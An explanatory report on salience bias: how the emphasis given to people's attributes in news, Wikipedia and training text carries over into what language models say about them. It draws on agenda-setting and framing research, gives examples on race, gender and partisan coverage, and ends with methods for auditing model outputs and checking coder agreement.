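# How the Framing of People in Training Text Shapes What Language Models Emphasise About Them

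## What salience means and how it differs from stereotype

Salience is how prominent a piece of information is in a text. Any description of a person makes some facts prominent and leaves others in the background or out altogether. Researchers in political communication have studied the effects of such choices since the late 1960s. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn to write from enormous collections of human text and people ask them about other people.

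Here are two accounts of an invented engineer.

> Hanne Verbeek is a structural engineer. In 2019 she led the rebuilding of the Aldmoor road bridge, which reopened four months early. She teaches technical drawing in the evenings. Her husband is a city councillor. In 1999 she was convicted of drink-driving and fined.

> Hanne Verbeek has a conviction for drink-driving. It dates from 1999, and she was fined. Her husband is a city councillor. She is a structural engineer who teaches technical drawing in the evenings and in 2019 led the rebuilding of the Aldmoor road bridge, which reopened four months early.

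Both accounts give the same facts, and both are accurate. The first presents Verbeek as an accomplished engineer with an old offence on her record. The second presents her as an offender who has a husband on the council and builds bridges. If a friend asked a reader of each account the next day who Verbeek is, the two readers would probably mention different facts first.

An *attribute* is anything a writer can say about a person, such as their occupation, gender, illness, marriage, or criminal record. An attribute's salience depends on whether the text mentions it, how early, and at what length. Verbeek's conviction takes up the last half-sentence of one account and the first two sentences of the other.

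Neither account shows a bias on its own. *Salience bias* is a systematic difference between the attributes that writers or models emphasise about some people and those they emphasise about others, or those a stated standard says they should emphasise. A newspaper would show salience bias if it opened its profiles of women engineers with their old convictions but left men's convictions to the end. So would a professional directory that promised to lead with people's work but didn't. Some comparison is necessary because facts have no natural order. Even chronological order, which seems neutral, would put Verbeek's conviction before her bridge.

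A *stereotype association* is a link between a group and a trait that leads a writer or model to assume that the group's members have the trait. Salience and stereotype association can occur together or separately. Suppose a hospital publishes profiles of two surgeons, a woman and a man, each with two children.

| | Even emphasis | Skewed emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| **No stereotype** | Both profiles open with the surgeon's operations and mention the children in the last line. | Every statement is true and checked, but her profile opens with her children and his leaves his children out. |
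| **Stereotype** | Both profiles open with operations and close with a line on character. Hers calls her gentle and his calls him decisive, and nobody asked a patient about either. | Her profile opens with her children and goes on to her supposed gentleness. His opens with operations. |

An editor who checks statements one at a time will catch the unsupported "gentle" but miss the skew in the pair of true profiles that treat the children differently, because that skew shows only when the profiles are compared. The two faults reinforce each other, since a writer who thinks of women as mothers will find a woman's children worth mentioning. Writers also tend to state whatever departs from their default and omit what seems obvious, which can skew a text without any belief about a group's character. Whether a given skew is morally wrong is a separate question.

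A current model's answer can also be factually correct and cover both sides but still favour one through space and order, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) point out in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*. They put 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, to eight models and analysed 6,645 answers. On questions that divide libertarians from authoritarians, the first argument was libertarian 62.5% of the time on average, and every model gave libertarian arguments more space than authoritarian ones. They measured this lean against a professional debater's list of the main arguments for and against, which does not establish how much space each argument deserves. The study is about arguments rather than people, but the problem has the same structure.

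### From issues to attributes

The idea that emphasis passes from a text to its readers comes from research on news. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people respond to public affairs largely through "pictures in our heads", which the press supplies. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested a version of this idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters which issues mattered most and compared the answers with how much attention newspapers, magazines and television gave each issue. The two rankings agreed closely. In their 1972 article they called this the *agenda-setting* function of the media, meaning that readers learn from a story's length and position how much importance to attach to its subject.

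In Chapel Hill, the salience of objects, in this case issues, appeared to pass from press to public, although a correlation in one town could also arise because editors follow their readers' concerns or because both follow events. The result suggested extending the idea to the attributes of objects, since coverage stresses some attributes over others. *Second-level agenda-setting* is the transfer of attribute salience, in which what coverage stresses about a person becomes what people say about that person.

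McCombs, Llamas and colleagues (1997), in *Candidate Images in Spanish Elections*, tested the second level in Pamplona during the regional and municipal elections of May 1995. In the week after the vote, they telephoned 299 randomly selected voters and asked what they would say about each candidate to a friend who knew nothing about the candidates. Ten coders went through the campaign's coverage in two local daily newspapers and on regional television news, along with the parties' advertisements. They sorted statements about candidates by substance (ideology, qualifications or personality) and by tone (positive, neutral or negative), and the researchers did the same for the voters' replies.

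This gave sixteen comparisons between a media agenda and the voters' agenda. Seven showed a significant positive correlation, at the lenient threshold of .10. If the comparisons were independent and there were no effect, chance would produce one or two. Tone matched better than substance, with significant correlations in four of the six comparisons on tone and three of the ten on substance. The highest correlation, +.88, was between the tone of one newspaper, *Diario de Noticias*, and the tone of voters' remarks about candidates for the regional parliament.

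Personality made up 68% of what voters said about the parliamentary candidates, compared with 32% in newspaper stories and 30% in television news. Voters took some of their emphasis from the coverage and evidently brought a good deal of their own. McCombs and colleagues also raise the possibility that the +.88 correlation reflects people choosing a paper that already shared their sympathies. They present their correlations as a necessary condition for the theory, one that could have failed, and leave the question of causation to later study designs.

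They also review evidence about timing. A study of the 1976 US presidential election compared the attributes of Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford that the *Chicago Tribune* stressed with those that Illinois voters mentioned afterwards, and found a median correlation of +.70. In that year's Democratic primaries, the correlation between *Newsweek*'s descriptions of the contenders and New York Democrats' descriptions rose from +.64 in February to +.83 in late March. A later study, *Candidate image in election campaigns*, combined three surveys during Israel's 2006 elections with an analysis of leading newspapers, and again found that public opinion changed along with the candidate attributes that the news emphasised. These findings are what one would expect if voters were learning from coverage, but they would look similar if the campaign influenced the press and the public together.

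Experiments avoid the problem of selective reading because the researcher decides who reads what. In experiments published in 1999, Spiro Kiousis, Philemon Bantimaroudis and Hyun Ban varied how media material portrayed political candidates and then asked participants for their impressions. Participants' impressions of the candidates' personalities mirrored the portrayal. But giving a candidate different traits changes the content of a portrayal as well as its emphasis, so the experiments are better evidence that readers absorb the attributes they are shown than that order and length alone shape impressions.

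### Framing, and a dispute over names

Many people would say that the second account of Verbeek "frames" her as an offender. Under the standard definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), a writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient than the rest, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists using it identified civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them and recommended supporting the other side. Placement and repetition raise salience, and what a writer leaves out matters as much as what they include.

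Entman also defines salience differently from the count of mentions, order and length given above. For him it means making information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable *to an audience*, so it depends on both the text and the reader. A single obscure mention can stand out if it fits what the reader already believes. Researchers can measure prominence in a text without consulting readers, but prominence does not guarantee an effect on them.

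McCombs thought framing was more or less the same as second-level agenda-setting, because he took framing an object to mean selecting a small number of related attributes for attention when discussing it. Scheufele (2000) objected that the two rest on different premises and that merging them would make the theory simpler but less accurate. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) explained the difference by what happens in the reader's mind. Agenda-setting works through *accessibility*, meaning that coverage makes a topic easier to recall, while framing works through *applicability*, in which a message connects two ideas so that people judge one by the other. A story might suggest, for example, that people judge taxes by their effect on unemployment. Opening with Verbeek's conviction makes the conviction easier to recall. If the writer also suggested judging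 her bridges by her driving record, that would be framing through applicability.

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, want to drop the bare word "framing". They separate *equivalence framing*, which presents the same information in logically equivalent forms, from *emphasis framing*, which changes the information itself. The classic example of equivalence framing is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. Cacciatore and colleagues object that any effect of emphasis framing may arise simply because one set of facts is more persuasive than another. Descriptions of people can involve either kind. The two accounts of Verbeek share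 all their facts and so are close to equivalence framing, while a profile that leaves out a surgeon's children changes the information and so is emphasis framing.

Weaver (2007), in *Thoughts on Agenda Setting, Framing, and Priming*, takes a middle position that seems right. Attribute agenda-setting and framing overlap, since both concern how texts depict things and not just which things they cover. But framing also includes causal reasoning and moral evaluation. "Guns deter crime", for example, is more an argument than an attribute of gun control. The psychology of agenda-setting, the simpler process, is also unsettled. Lee and McLeod (2020) find that accessibility does not adequately explain it, and propose that people also judge whether a consideration is worth using.

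Most of this disagreement is about what happens in readers' minds, and both sides can count the same features of a text. It therefore makes sense to use *salience* for how prominent an attribute is, and *framing* only for selection and prominence that favour one interpretation of the subject.

### How a language model is trained

A *corpus* is the collection of texts a model learns from. For a large model, it includes much of the public web. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) lists the people who shape it: countless authors who did not know a model would learn from their writing, and the engineers whose crawlers gather the pages and whose filters discard some of them.

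*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model's one task is *next-token prediction*, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows. If the text so far is "Hanne Verbeek is a" and the next word is "structural", a model that gave "structural" a probability of 0.30 receives a penalty of about 1.2, and one that gave it 0.02 receives about 3.9. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

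That penalty falls as the model gets better at predicting what writers put next, regardless of whether a statement is fair or is the most important thing about Verbeek. If writers usually mention the conviction first, a model that predicts well will give it a high probability.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on short biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and so on. Each biography gave every attribute one sentence and put the sentences in random order, so no attribute was systematically more salient than the others. The study then measured how well the models predicted the words that carry the facts, such as "Shanghai" after "is a native of". Texts about real people are far less even, and this report is concerned with that unevenness.

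A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Typically the model first learns to imitate example answers, then trains on comparisons between answers rated by people or other models, and often goes through trial and error with rewards after that. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training called *midtraining*, which *Assert, don't describe* (2026) describes as a curated phase, increasingly used to install particular behaviours with small sets of synthetic text. These later stages can also change what a model emphasises. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that post-training made some topics, such as renewable energy, far more likely to appear in answers and others, such as alternative economic systems, less likely.

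### The model as audience and as source

A language model is, up to a point, like a diligent newspaper reader. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) conclude that agenda-setting effects are clearest for matters most people do not meet in their own lives, such as foreign policy or government scandal. A language model has no direct experience of anyone, so its corpus is its only evidence about Verbeek. It is also under more direct pressure to absorb emphasis than a human reader, who can skim or forget, because pretraining scores its prediction of every token.

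The comparison fails in several ways, though. Human audiences choose what they read, which made the +.88 correlation in Pamplona hard to interpret, whereas developers choose what models are trained on. Human readers also differ in what they already know and how much guidance they want, and Weaver notes that the same coverage does not affect them all equally.

Models also don't simply repeat whatever is most frequent. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had models summarise documents, including reports of clinical trials, at different lengths. The models included the condition being treated even in ten-word summaries, but included the study design and the statistical significance of the results mainly in summaries of a hundred words or more. How often a kind of information occurs in the genre did not by itself predict what the models kept, so counting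 mentions in a corpus is not enough to predict what a model will emphasise.

The wording of training text matters, and it may affect models differently from human readers. *Assert, don't describe*, a paper on animal welfare, found that training a model on evaluative and moralised text shifted it more than training it on concrete sensory descriptions of the same scenarios.

Newspaper readers go through nothing really comparable to post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to give in to users, in 29 families of models from pretraining to release. The pattern of where a model gave in at the end of pretraining bore almost no resemblance to the finished model's pattern, with a median score of 0.03 on a scale where the finished model scores 1. Emphasis on people's attributes may behave differently from sycophancy, but the result is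 a reason not to attribute everything a finished assistant does to its pretraining corpus.

A model is also a source of information, as the newspaper was for the voters of Pamplona. *The Language Blind Spot* (2026), a study of how models present brands, applies agenda-setting theory to models and treats them as gatekeepers that determine which information reaches their users. Unlike a newspaper, which prints one front page that anyone can inspect, a model writes a new text for each request, and different models may disagree. Earlier work cited in the study found that three models named the same top brand in only 41.6% of product categories.

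Emphasis can therefore pass from corpus to model and then from model to user, and evidence of one transfer does not establish the other. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, for instance, measured salience in what models write and left its effect on users to future work.

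## Which attributes writers mention about people

Both accounts of Hanne Verbeek leave out almost everything that is true of her, including that she can walk, that she can read, and that she had parents. But if she used a wheelchair, many writers would mention it, some in the first sentence. A model trained on profiles of engineers would therefore encounter occasional mentions of wheelchairs but almost none of walking.

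### What goes without saying

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described how cooperative speakers follow a *maxim of quantity*, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. The linguist Stephen Levinson (2000) asked what makes something too obvious to mention. In his account, an expression has a *default interpretation*, usually the most typical case, which listeners assume unless the speaker marks the situation as different. People who hear about a banana picture a yellow one, so a speaker has a reason to mention its colour mainly when it is green. "Green banana" tends to appear in text more often than "yellow banana". The gap between how often something is true and how often people write it down is called *reporting bias*.

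Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, apply the idea to descriptions of people. They compare two captions from a collection of photographs, "a little girl in a pink dress" and "an Asian girl in a pink dress". The first girl is white, which the caption writer apparently thought too obvious to mention. Being Asian is a *marked attribute* here, meaning that writers state it more often because it departs from what they treat as the default.

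Readers cannot tell from such captions how many girls of each ethnicity the photographs show, because "a girl" may be a white girl or an Asian girl whose ethnicity the writer left out. Suppose a collection shows 90 white girls and 10 Asian girls, and the captions state the ethnicity of five of the Asian girls and one of the white girls. Someone with only the captions would think Asian girls outnumbered white girls five to one. The number of mentions depends on how common an attribute is and on how often writers state it when it is true. In this example, writers state ethnicity for half of the Asian girls and about 1% of the white girls, but calculating those rates requires the photographs. Most studies of large text collections have nothing equivalent to the photographs.

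### Race in the news

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez counted how often a racial descriptor came directly before "person", "woman" and "man" in the NOW (News on the Web) corpus, which holds about 20 billion words from English-language online newspapers and magazines. They then tested language models for the same pattern. The table gives the corpus counts per 10,000 uses of each noun.

| Descriptor | person | woman | man |
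|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38 | 160 | 130 |
| White | 19 | 48 | 53 |
| Asian | 1.7 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Hispanic | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Native American | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Native Hawaiian | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

"Asian" came before "woman" nearly three times as often as before "man", and every descriptor except "white" appeared most often with "woman". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that being a woman may itself be a marked attribute that adds to the effect of any others. They also mention the sexualisation of Asian women.

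The figures for "Black" fit the account of defaults. News writers put "Black" before "woman" more than three times as often as "white", in a corpus drawn mostly from a country where white people outnumber Black people about five to one. The figures for "white" fit it less well, because if writers simply left whiteness unmentioned, the word should be near the bottom of the table, but it is second in every column.

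Writers mention white people often partly because there are many of them to write about. When Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez compared their counts with census figures, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of .67, so writers mention larger groups more often. The linear correlation was only .21, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so mentions do not rise in proportion to a group's size. The comparison rests on eighteen figures and assumes the same racial mix among women and men.

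Dividing the counts by the size of each group is more informative. In the 2020 census, about 62% of Americans were white, 12% Black, 6% Asian and 19% Hispanic. If the women in the news were a cross-section of the country, writers would be stating race for about 13% of Black women, 2% of Asian women and 0.8% of white women. The women in the news are far from a cross-section, so only large differences mean much, but the seventeenfold difference between Black and white women is large. By this estimate, "white" appears often in total but rarely per white woman, as we would expect if writers treat white as the default.

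Hispanic women are an exception to the pattern, with a rate of about 0.1%, well below that of white women. However, the count used only one descriptor for each group, so it missed cases where journalists wrote "Latina" or "Mexican American".

Which attributes writers leave unstated also depends on the subject. A caption about a pink dress can omit that the woman wearing it is white. American discussion of race often treats it as a matter of Black and white, and readers of a story about a segregated school would need to know whether a woman in it was white.

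### Women and men in Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors follow the same habit when they assign articles to categories. Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, point out that Barack Obama's article was in the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's was in "Governors of Texas", not "White Governors of Texas". They gathered articles about Americans with no racial marking and estimated that 90% of the people were white. They excluded football and basketball players because editors very often left their race unmarked, and they noticed the same pattern for jazz musicians. This fits Levinson's account if readers do not assume that a basketball player is white.

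Gender works similarly. *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) recounts a controversy over Wikipedia editors moving women from "American Novelists" to "American Women Novelists" while leaving men in the original category.

Wikipedia articles about women and men also differ. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) looked up three lists of notable people in the English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Russian editions. Women on the lists were slightly more likely than men to have an article, although *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of Wikipedia research, reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have one than similarly notable white men. The wording differed much more. Wagner and colleagues identified the 150 words in each edition that best distinguished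 articles about women from articles about men. Between 23% and 32% of the words typical of women concerned family, relationships or gender, compared with 0% to 4% of the words typical of men. In the English edition, the words most typical of men related to baseball, football and infantry.

They write that in the English edition, an article that mentions divorce is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than a man. The figure is 4.8 in Russian, 4.7 in German, and 4.2 in Spanish, Italian and French. These ratios are easy to misread because they compare how often the word occurs in articles about women with how often it occurs in articles about men, and there are far more articles about men. Their largest list had 12,685 articles about women and 96,796 about men. If 8.8% of the articles about women and 2% of those about men mentioned divorce, the ratio would be 4.4, but the word would appear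 in about 1,100 articles about women and 1,900 about men.

"Divorce" is better evidence than "husband" or "female" because a divorce usually involves one woman and one man. "Husband" has a ratio of 9.2, partly because most married women have husbands and most married men have wives, and partly because articles about women often discuss their husbands' careers, as *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022) notes. "Female" has a ratio of 8.2, while articles about men rarely use words such as "masculine", which suggests that editors treat being male as the default.

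Graells-Garrido and colleagues found a similar skew in the infobox, the panel of basic facts beside an article. Across some 890,000 biographies in English, infoboxes listed a spouse for 6.86% of women and 1.56% of men. The phrase "first woman" was also among the expressions most typical of the introductions to women's articles. But when the researchers sorted the vocabulary of introductions into twenty categories, such as family, health and work, only two differed significantly. Words about sexuality were more frequent for women and words about thinking for men, while the family category showed no significant difference. They concluded that there were more similarities than differences.

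#### Is it gender or occupation?

Women make up 9% of athletes, the largest occupational group in Wikipedia's biographies, and 25% of artists, a group that includes actors. Infoboxes for sportspeople have fields for teams and positions, and the press has long taken more interest in film stars' marriages than in footballers'. Differences in which attributes are mentioned for women and men could therefore be due in large part to differences in occupation.

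Field and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each article about a woman with one about a man that shared as many categories as possible, giving more weight to rare categories such as "American short story writers" than to common ones such as "Living people". This produced 64,828 pairs of people who were alive in 2020. In the paired articles, the general sports terms dropped out of the most typical words for men and "wife" appeared, just as "husband" did for women. Earlier studies had reported that women's articles were longer than men's, but in the pairs they were shorter, at 669 words against 792. Articles about African Americans looked much longer than those about other Americans before pairing, but afterwards there was no significant difference.

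The clearest differences in emphasis that remained after pairing concern small groups. The "Personal Life" section made up 8.5% of the length of articles about non-binary people, compared with 2.7% for the people paired with them. For transgender women, the figures were 7.3% and 1.9%. Field and colleagues found that these sections often dwell on gender identity. There were only 127 and 134 pairs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

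The subject's date of birth also matters. In *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016) compared the introductions of articles about people born before 1900 with those about people born later. Gender, family and relationships were more prominent among the expressions typical of women in both periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the earlier one. In infoboxes, by contrast, the significant difference was among more recent people, with editors naming a spouse more often for women. The word counts are compatible with two explanations. Editors may have become more even-handed in introductions sooner than in other parts of the article, or the facts that survive about women of earlier centuries may be mostly about their families.

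#### The same marriage in two places

In 1930 the actress Loretta Young, aged 17, eloped to Yuma, Arizona, with the actor Grant Withers, who was 26. The marriage was annulled the following year, just as their film *Too Young to Marry* came out. Wikipedia told the story in nearly the same words in both of their articles, but put it under "Career" in hers and "Personal Life" in his.

Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, use this example to introduce a study of where editors put events. They collected the "Career" and "Personal Life" sections for celebrities in eight occupations, from writers to chefs, and compared equal numbers of women and men within each occupation. They used a program to find words for events, such as "marriage" or "election", and ranked the words by how much more common each was in one sex's sections. To check whether the program worked equally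 well for women and men, they swapped names and pronouns in sample sentences and corrected the counts where its accuracy changed.

Among writers, the five events most typical of women's career sections included "divorce", "marriage" and "wedding". The men's five were "argue", "election", "protest", "rise" and "shoot". "Divorce" and "wedding" were also on the career list for actresses, and marriage in some form was on the lists for female comedians, podcasters and dancers. None of the men's career lists included marriage or divorce. "Award" was typical of male dancers' personal sections.

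Artists, chefs and musicians fit the pattern less well. Marriage isn't among the typical career events for women in those three occupations, and among chefs it was the men whose personal sections stood out for births and divorces. The rankings also show which events differ most between women and men, not how often they occur, so they don't show what share of actresses' career sections mention a wedding. Still, this is a clearer case of salience than the word counts. An editor could defend every sentence about Young's elopement as true and relevant, but the elopement would still interrupt the account of her career and not his. Sun and Peng recommend that editors keep personal events in the personal section and professional ones in the career section for everybody, a rule that is easy to check.

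### An encyclopedia written by a model

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok, and presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that much of its content derives heavily from Wikipedia, so it has probably inherited many of the Wikipedia editors' choices about what to mention. Articles about elected officials differed from Wikipedia more than most. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which examined articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, found that Grokipedia largely kept the structure of who does what to whom but used more moralised language and emphasised conflict more.

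Grokipedia, Elon Musk's encyclopedia, calls Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, a "longstanding pro-life advocate" in a sentence reporting that in 2019 he signed a law banning abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports the signing without that description. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) tested whether this difference was typical. They used a text classifier to estimate, for each sentence in the biographies of 1,614 US politicians, how likely its author was to support conservatives or liberals. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, they then compared these estimates with how conservative the politician's votes were.

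The more conservative a politician was, the more conservative their biography read in both encyclopedias, but the relationship was 2.08 times as steep in Grokipedia. The result held within each party, among current members of Congress, and among articles of similar length. Grokipedia made the most liberal politicians sound more liberal, and the most conservative sound more conservative, than the other encyclopedia did.

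This could mean that Grokipedia takes its subjects' side, or just that it mentions their political positions more. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot distinguish the two. The second would be a difference in salience, with Grokipedia giving ideology space that Wikipedia gives to something else. The sentence about DeWine appears to do both, because "pro-life advocate" is true of him, comes first, and is the description his supporters would choose.

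Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, offer some support for the first reading. They asked four language models, including Grok, to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government, and all four rated Grokipedia less neutral. The models also rated both encyclopedias as favourable to politicians overall, with Grokipedia particularly favouring those on the economic right and Wikipedia favouring social liberals. Vlahos and colleagues recognise that models are not impartial judges, but there is no obvious reason to expect Grok to be biased against its own encyclopedia.

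### Police killings in partisan news

Ziems and Yang (2021), in *To Protect and To Serve?*, had a separate record of the facts, which the NOW counts lack. They took the names of people killed by US police between 2013 and 2020 from the database Mapping Police Violence, which also lists each victim's race and whether they were armed, attacked the officer, fled, or had a known mental illness. For each name they collected up to 30 news articles from the month after the death, for a total of about 82,000 articles on some 7,700 killings. Most were from outlets with no political rating, so the partisan comparison uses only 1,090 articles from left-wing outlets and 1,002 from right-wing ones.

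Ziems and Yang's program first identified which words referred to the victim and which to the police, because a simple search for "white" would also find white officers and white cars. It started from the victim's name and words such as "daughter" or "sheriff", then used software that links pronouns and other expressions to the person they refer to. In an article about the death of 15-year-old Jordan Edwards, for example, it identified "killer" as a description of the officer. The program counted a mention of race only when the word was grammatically attached to the victim. It counted an attack when the victim was the subject of a verb such as "stab" or was using the weapon listed in the database, or when someone drove at an officer.

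They did not do this for every attribute. For flight, mental illness and criminal record, the program searched for telltale words anywhere in the article. To interpret "armed", they relied on reporting bias, which was also the subject of their study, and assumed that the word referred to the victim on the grounds that an armed officer is not newsworthy.

The first two columns of figures show the percentage of all articles that mention each attribute. The last two include only killings where the database confirms the attribute.

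| Attribute | Liberal, all | Conservative, all | Liberal, confirmed | Conservative, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 43.9 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 70.1 |
| Attacking | 36.9 | 53.9 | 38.1 | 57.5 |
| Fleeing | 22.8 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 60.4 |
| Unarmed | 19.5 | 11.0 | 36.5 | 21.8 |
| Mental illness | 18.1 | 14.5 | 43.3 | 32.0 |
| Race | 42.8 | 21.4 | 61.2 (Black victims) | 37.3 (Black victims) |

Conservative outlets more often mentioned details that might justify the shooting, while liberal outlets more often mentioned details that might count against it. The difference was small for criminal records, which 65.5% of conservative articles and 61.3% of liberal ones mentioned. That measure is crude, since an article counted if words such as "cocaine" or "robbed" appeared anywhere in it.

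Liberal and conservative articles also differed in the order of details. Among articles that said the victim was armed, conservative ones tended to mention it slightly earlier. Among those that discussed racism in policing or other police killings, liberal ones did so much earlier. News writers usually put what they consider most important first, so a reader who stops after two paragraphs gets a more partisan version than one who finishes.

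#### How much depends on which killings they covered?

Conservative outlets might mention weapons more simply because a larger share of the killings they cover involve armed victims. The victim was armed in 64.8% of the cases in conservative articles and 58.0% of those in liberal articles, and had attacked the officer in 48.6% and 35.1%, respectively. Ziems and Yang call this agenda-setting, using the term for how much coverage outlets give to different events rather than for the effect on readers.

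Ziems and Yang answer that the differences in emphasis grow when they look only at confirmed cases. In percentage points, the gap grows in five rows of the table but shrinks for "armed", from 14.9 points to 11.1.

Their figures allow a more direct test. If conservative outlets had covered armed and other victims in the same proportions as liberal outlets, without changing how they wrote about either group, about 56.6% of their articles would have mentioned that the victim was armed. The gap with liberal outlets would have been 12.7 points, so choice of cases explains roughly 15% of the original gap. For attacks, the same calculation reduces the gap from 17.0 points to 16.1, or by about 6%. Conservative and liberal outlets did not differ significantly in how often they covered cases involving flight or mental illness. The calculation adjusts for only one attribute at a time, and the killings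 could differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of the difference comes from how journalists described the victims.

The program's measure of whether an article mentions an attack by the victim may be unreliable. By the same arithmetic, the program found such an attack in liberal articles in about 36% of cases where the database lists none, and in 38% where it lists one. Some of those articles may repeat a police claim that the database does not accept, but in others the program probably made a mistake. When one person checked 50 articles by hand, about a quarter of the attacks and a third of the mentions of race that the program had found were wrong. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between outlets rather than create one. But conservative articles also refer to the victim about a third more often, which gives the program more chances to find something in them.

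Two further problems come from how Ziems and Yang gathered the articles. They searched by victims' names, so they missed articles that don't name the victim, and they suspect those articles may be particularly favourable to the police. The liberal articles may also have included more opinion pieces. In a sample of 50 articles from each side, 18% of the liberal ones were opinion and 6% of the conservative ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. An imbalance would matter because a columnist writing about racism has more reason to mention race than a reporter covering an incident.

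Across the whole collection, the number of people protesting on a given day also helped to predict how many articles over the next two days mentioned the victim's race or that the victim was unarmed. The number of such articles did not help to predict how many people protested. The correlations were below .10, so protests account for very little of the variation in coverage.

Both liberal and conservative outlets mentioned the victim's race more often when the victim was Black. Liberal outlets stated it in 61% of articles about Black victims and 20% of articles about white victims, and conservative outlets did so in 37% and 15%. Because the database records each victim's race, these are true rates of mention, for which the NOW corpus gave only indirect evidence. The rates fit the idea that both groups of journalists treat white as the default. They also fit a simpler explanation, that many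 Americans think race may have had something to do with why an officer shot a Black person and seldom wonder about it when the victim is white.

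## How emphasis on attributes is measured

Ziems and Yang studied existing newspaper articles, so they could not be sure that journalists at different outlets had the same facts. Someone studying a language model can supply the facts, ask for a description, and then ask again with one detail changed. The method is still *content analysis*, which McCombs and colleagues used in Pamplona. Researchers decide in advance what to look for, have coders look for it in every text, and count the results.

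Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model emphasises different things about female and male surgeons. She writes a 200-word fact sheet about an invented transplant surgeon, covering five attributes: the surgeon's operations, research prize, teaching, two children, and love of sailing. She makes two versions, called a *counterfactual pair*, that differ only in the surgeon's first name (Maren or Martin Holt) and pronouns. She then asks the model to turn each version into a profile of about 120 words for a hospital website.

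### Collecting and coding the text

Without the fact sheet, an omission would be hard to interpret, because a model writing about a real surgeon from memory may leave out a prize it never learned about. Having a model write from memory is the right test of what it absorbed in training, but the auditor then needs a separate record of the facts.

One profile per surgeon is not enough, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model mentions an attribute half the time, five profiles will all agree with each other about once in sixteen tries. A hundred profiles fix the rate to within about ten percentage points, so the auditor collects a hundred for each name. (Researchers can also compare how well a model predicts alternative texts, a *perplexity comparison*, but that does not show what the model would write.)

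Next she writes a *codebook*, which lists the attributes and gives rules for borderline cases, such as whether "a busy family life" counts as mentioning the children. Marschlich (2021) describes a typical codebook from a study of how newspapers in Taiwan and Singapore covered the 2014 Hong Kong protests. The study's coders sorted each article by tone and by eight substantive attributes, including conflict, responsibility and human interest.

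The coder may be a language model. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) gave several models a human codebook in their instructions and tested them against human labels for 500 news articles about mpox. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model reads short stories and fills in a form with each character's job, economic status, education, family situation and personality. This form suits a study of which traits a model assigns to people. A study of salience also needs a "not mentioned" value for every attribute, because the auditor counts omissions as well as mentions.

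Two coders should work on the same sample independently, to check that the codebook means the same thing to both. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor guide. Suppose both find the children in 45 of 100 profiles, both find no mention in another 45, and they split evenly on the remaining 10. They agree 90% of the time, but two people answering by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

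κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. It can be much lower for a rarer attribute, such as whether a profile presents the surgeon as exceptional for their sex. If both coders find this in 2 of 100 profiles, neither finds it in 90, and each finds it in 4 where the other doesn't, they agree 92% of the time but kappa is only 0.29. Because both coders almost always answer "no", they would agree 89% of the time by chance.

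*Krippendorff's alpha* follows the same idea. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works with more than two coders, missing codes and ranked categories. Klaus Krippendorff recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Published values often fall between these thresholds or below both. The coders in Marschlich's example reached a kappa of 0.76. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines, included a category for "us versus them" language. Two people reached only 0.51 on it, and the researchers demoted it to a supplementary indicator.

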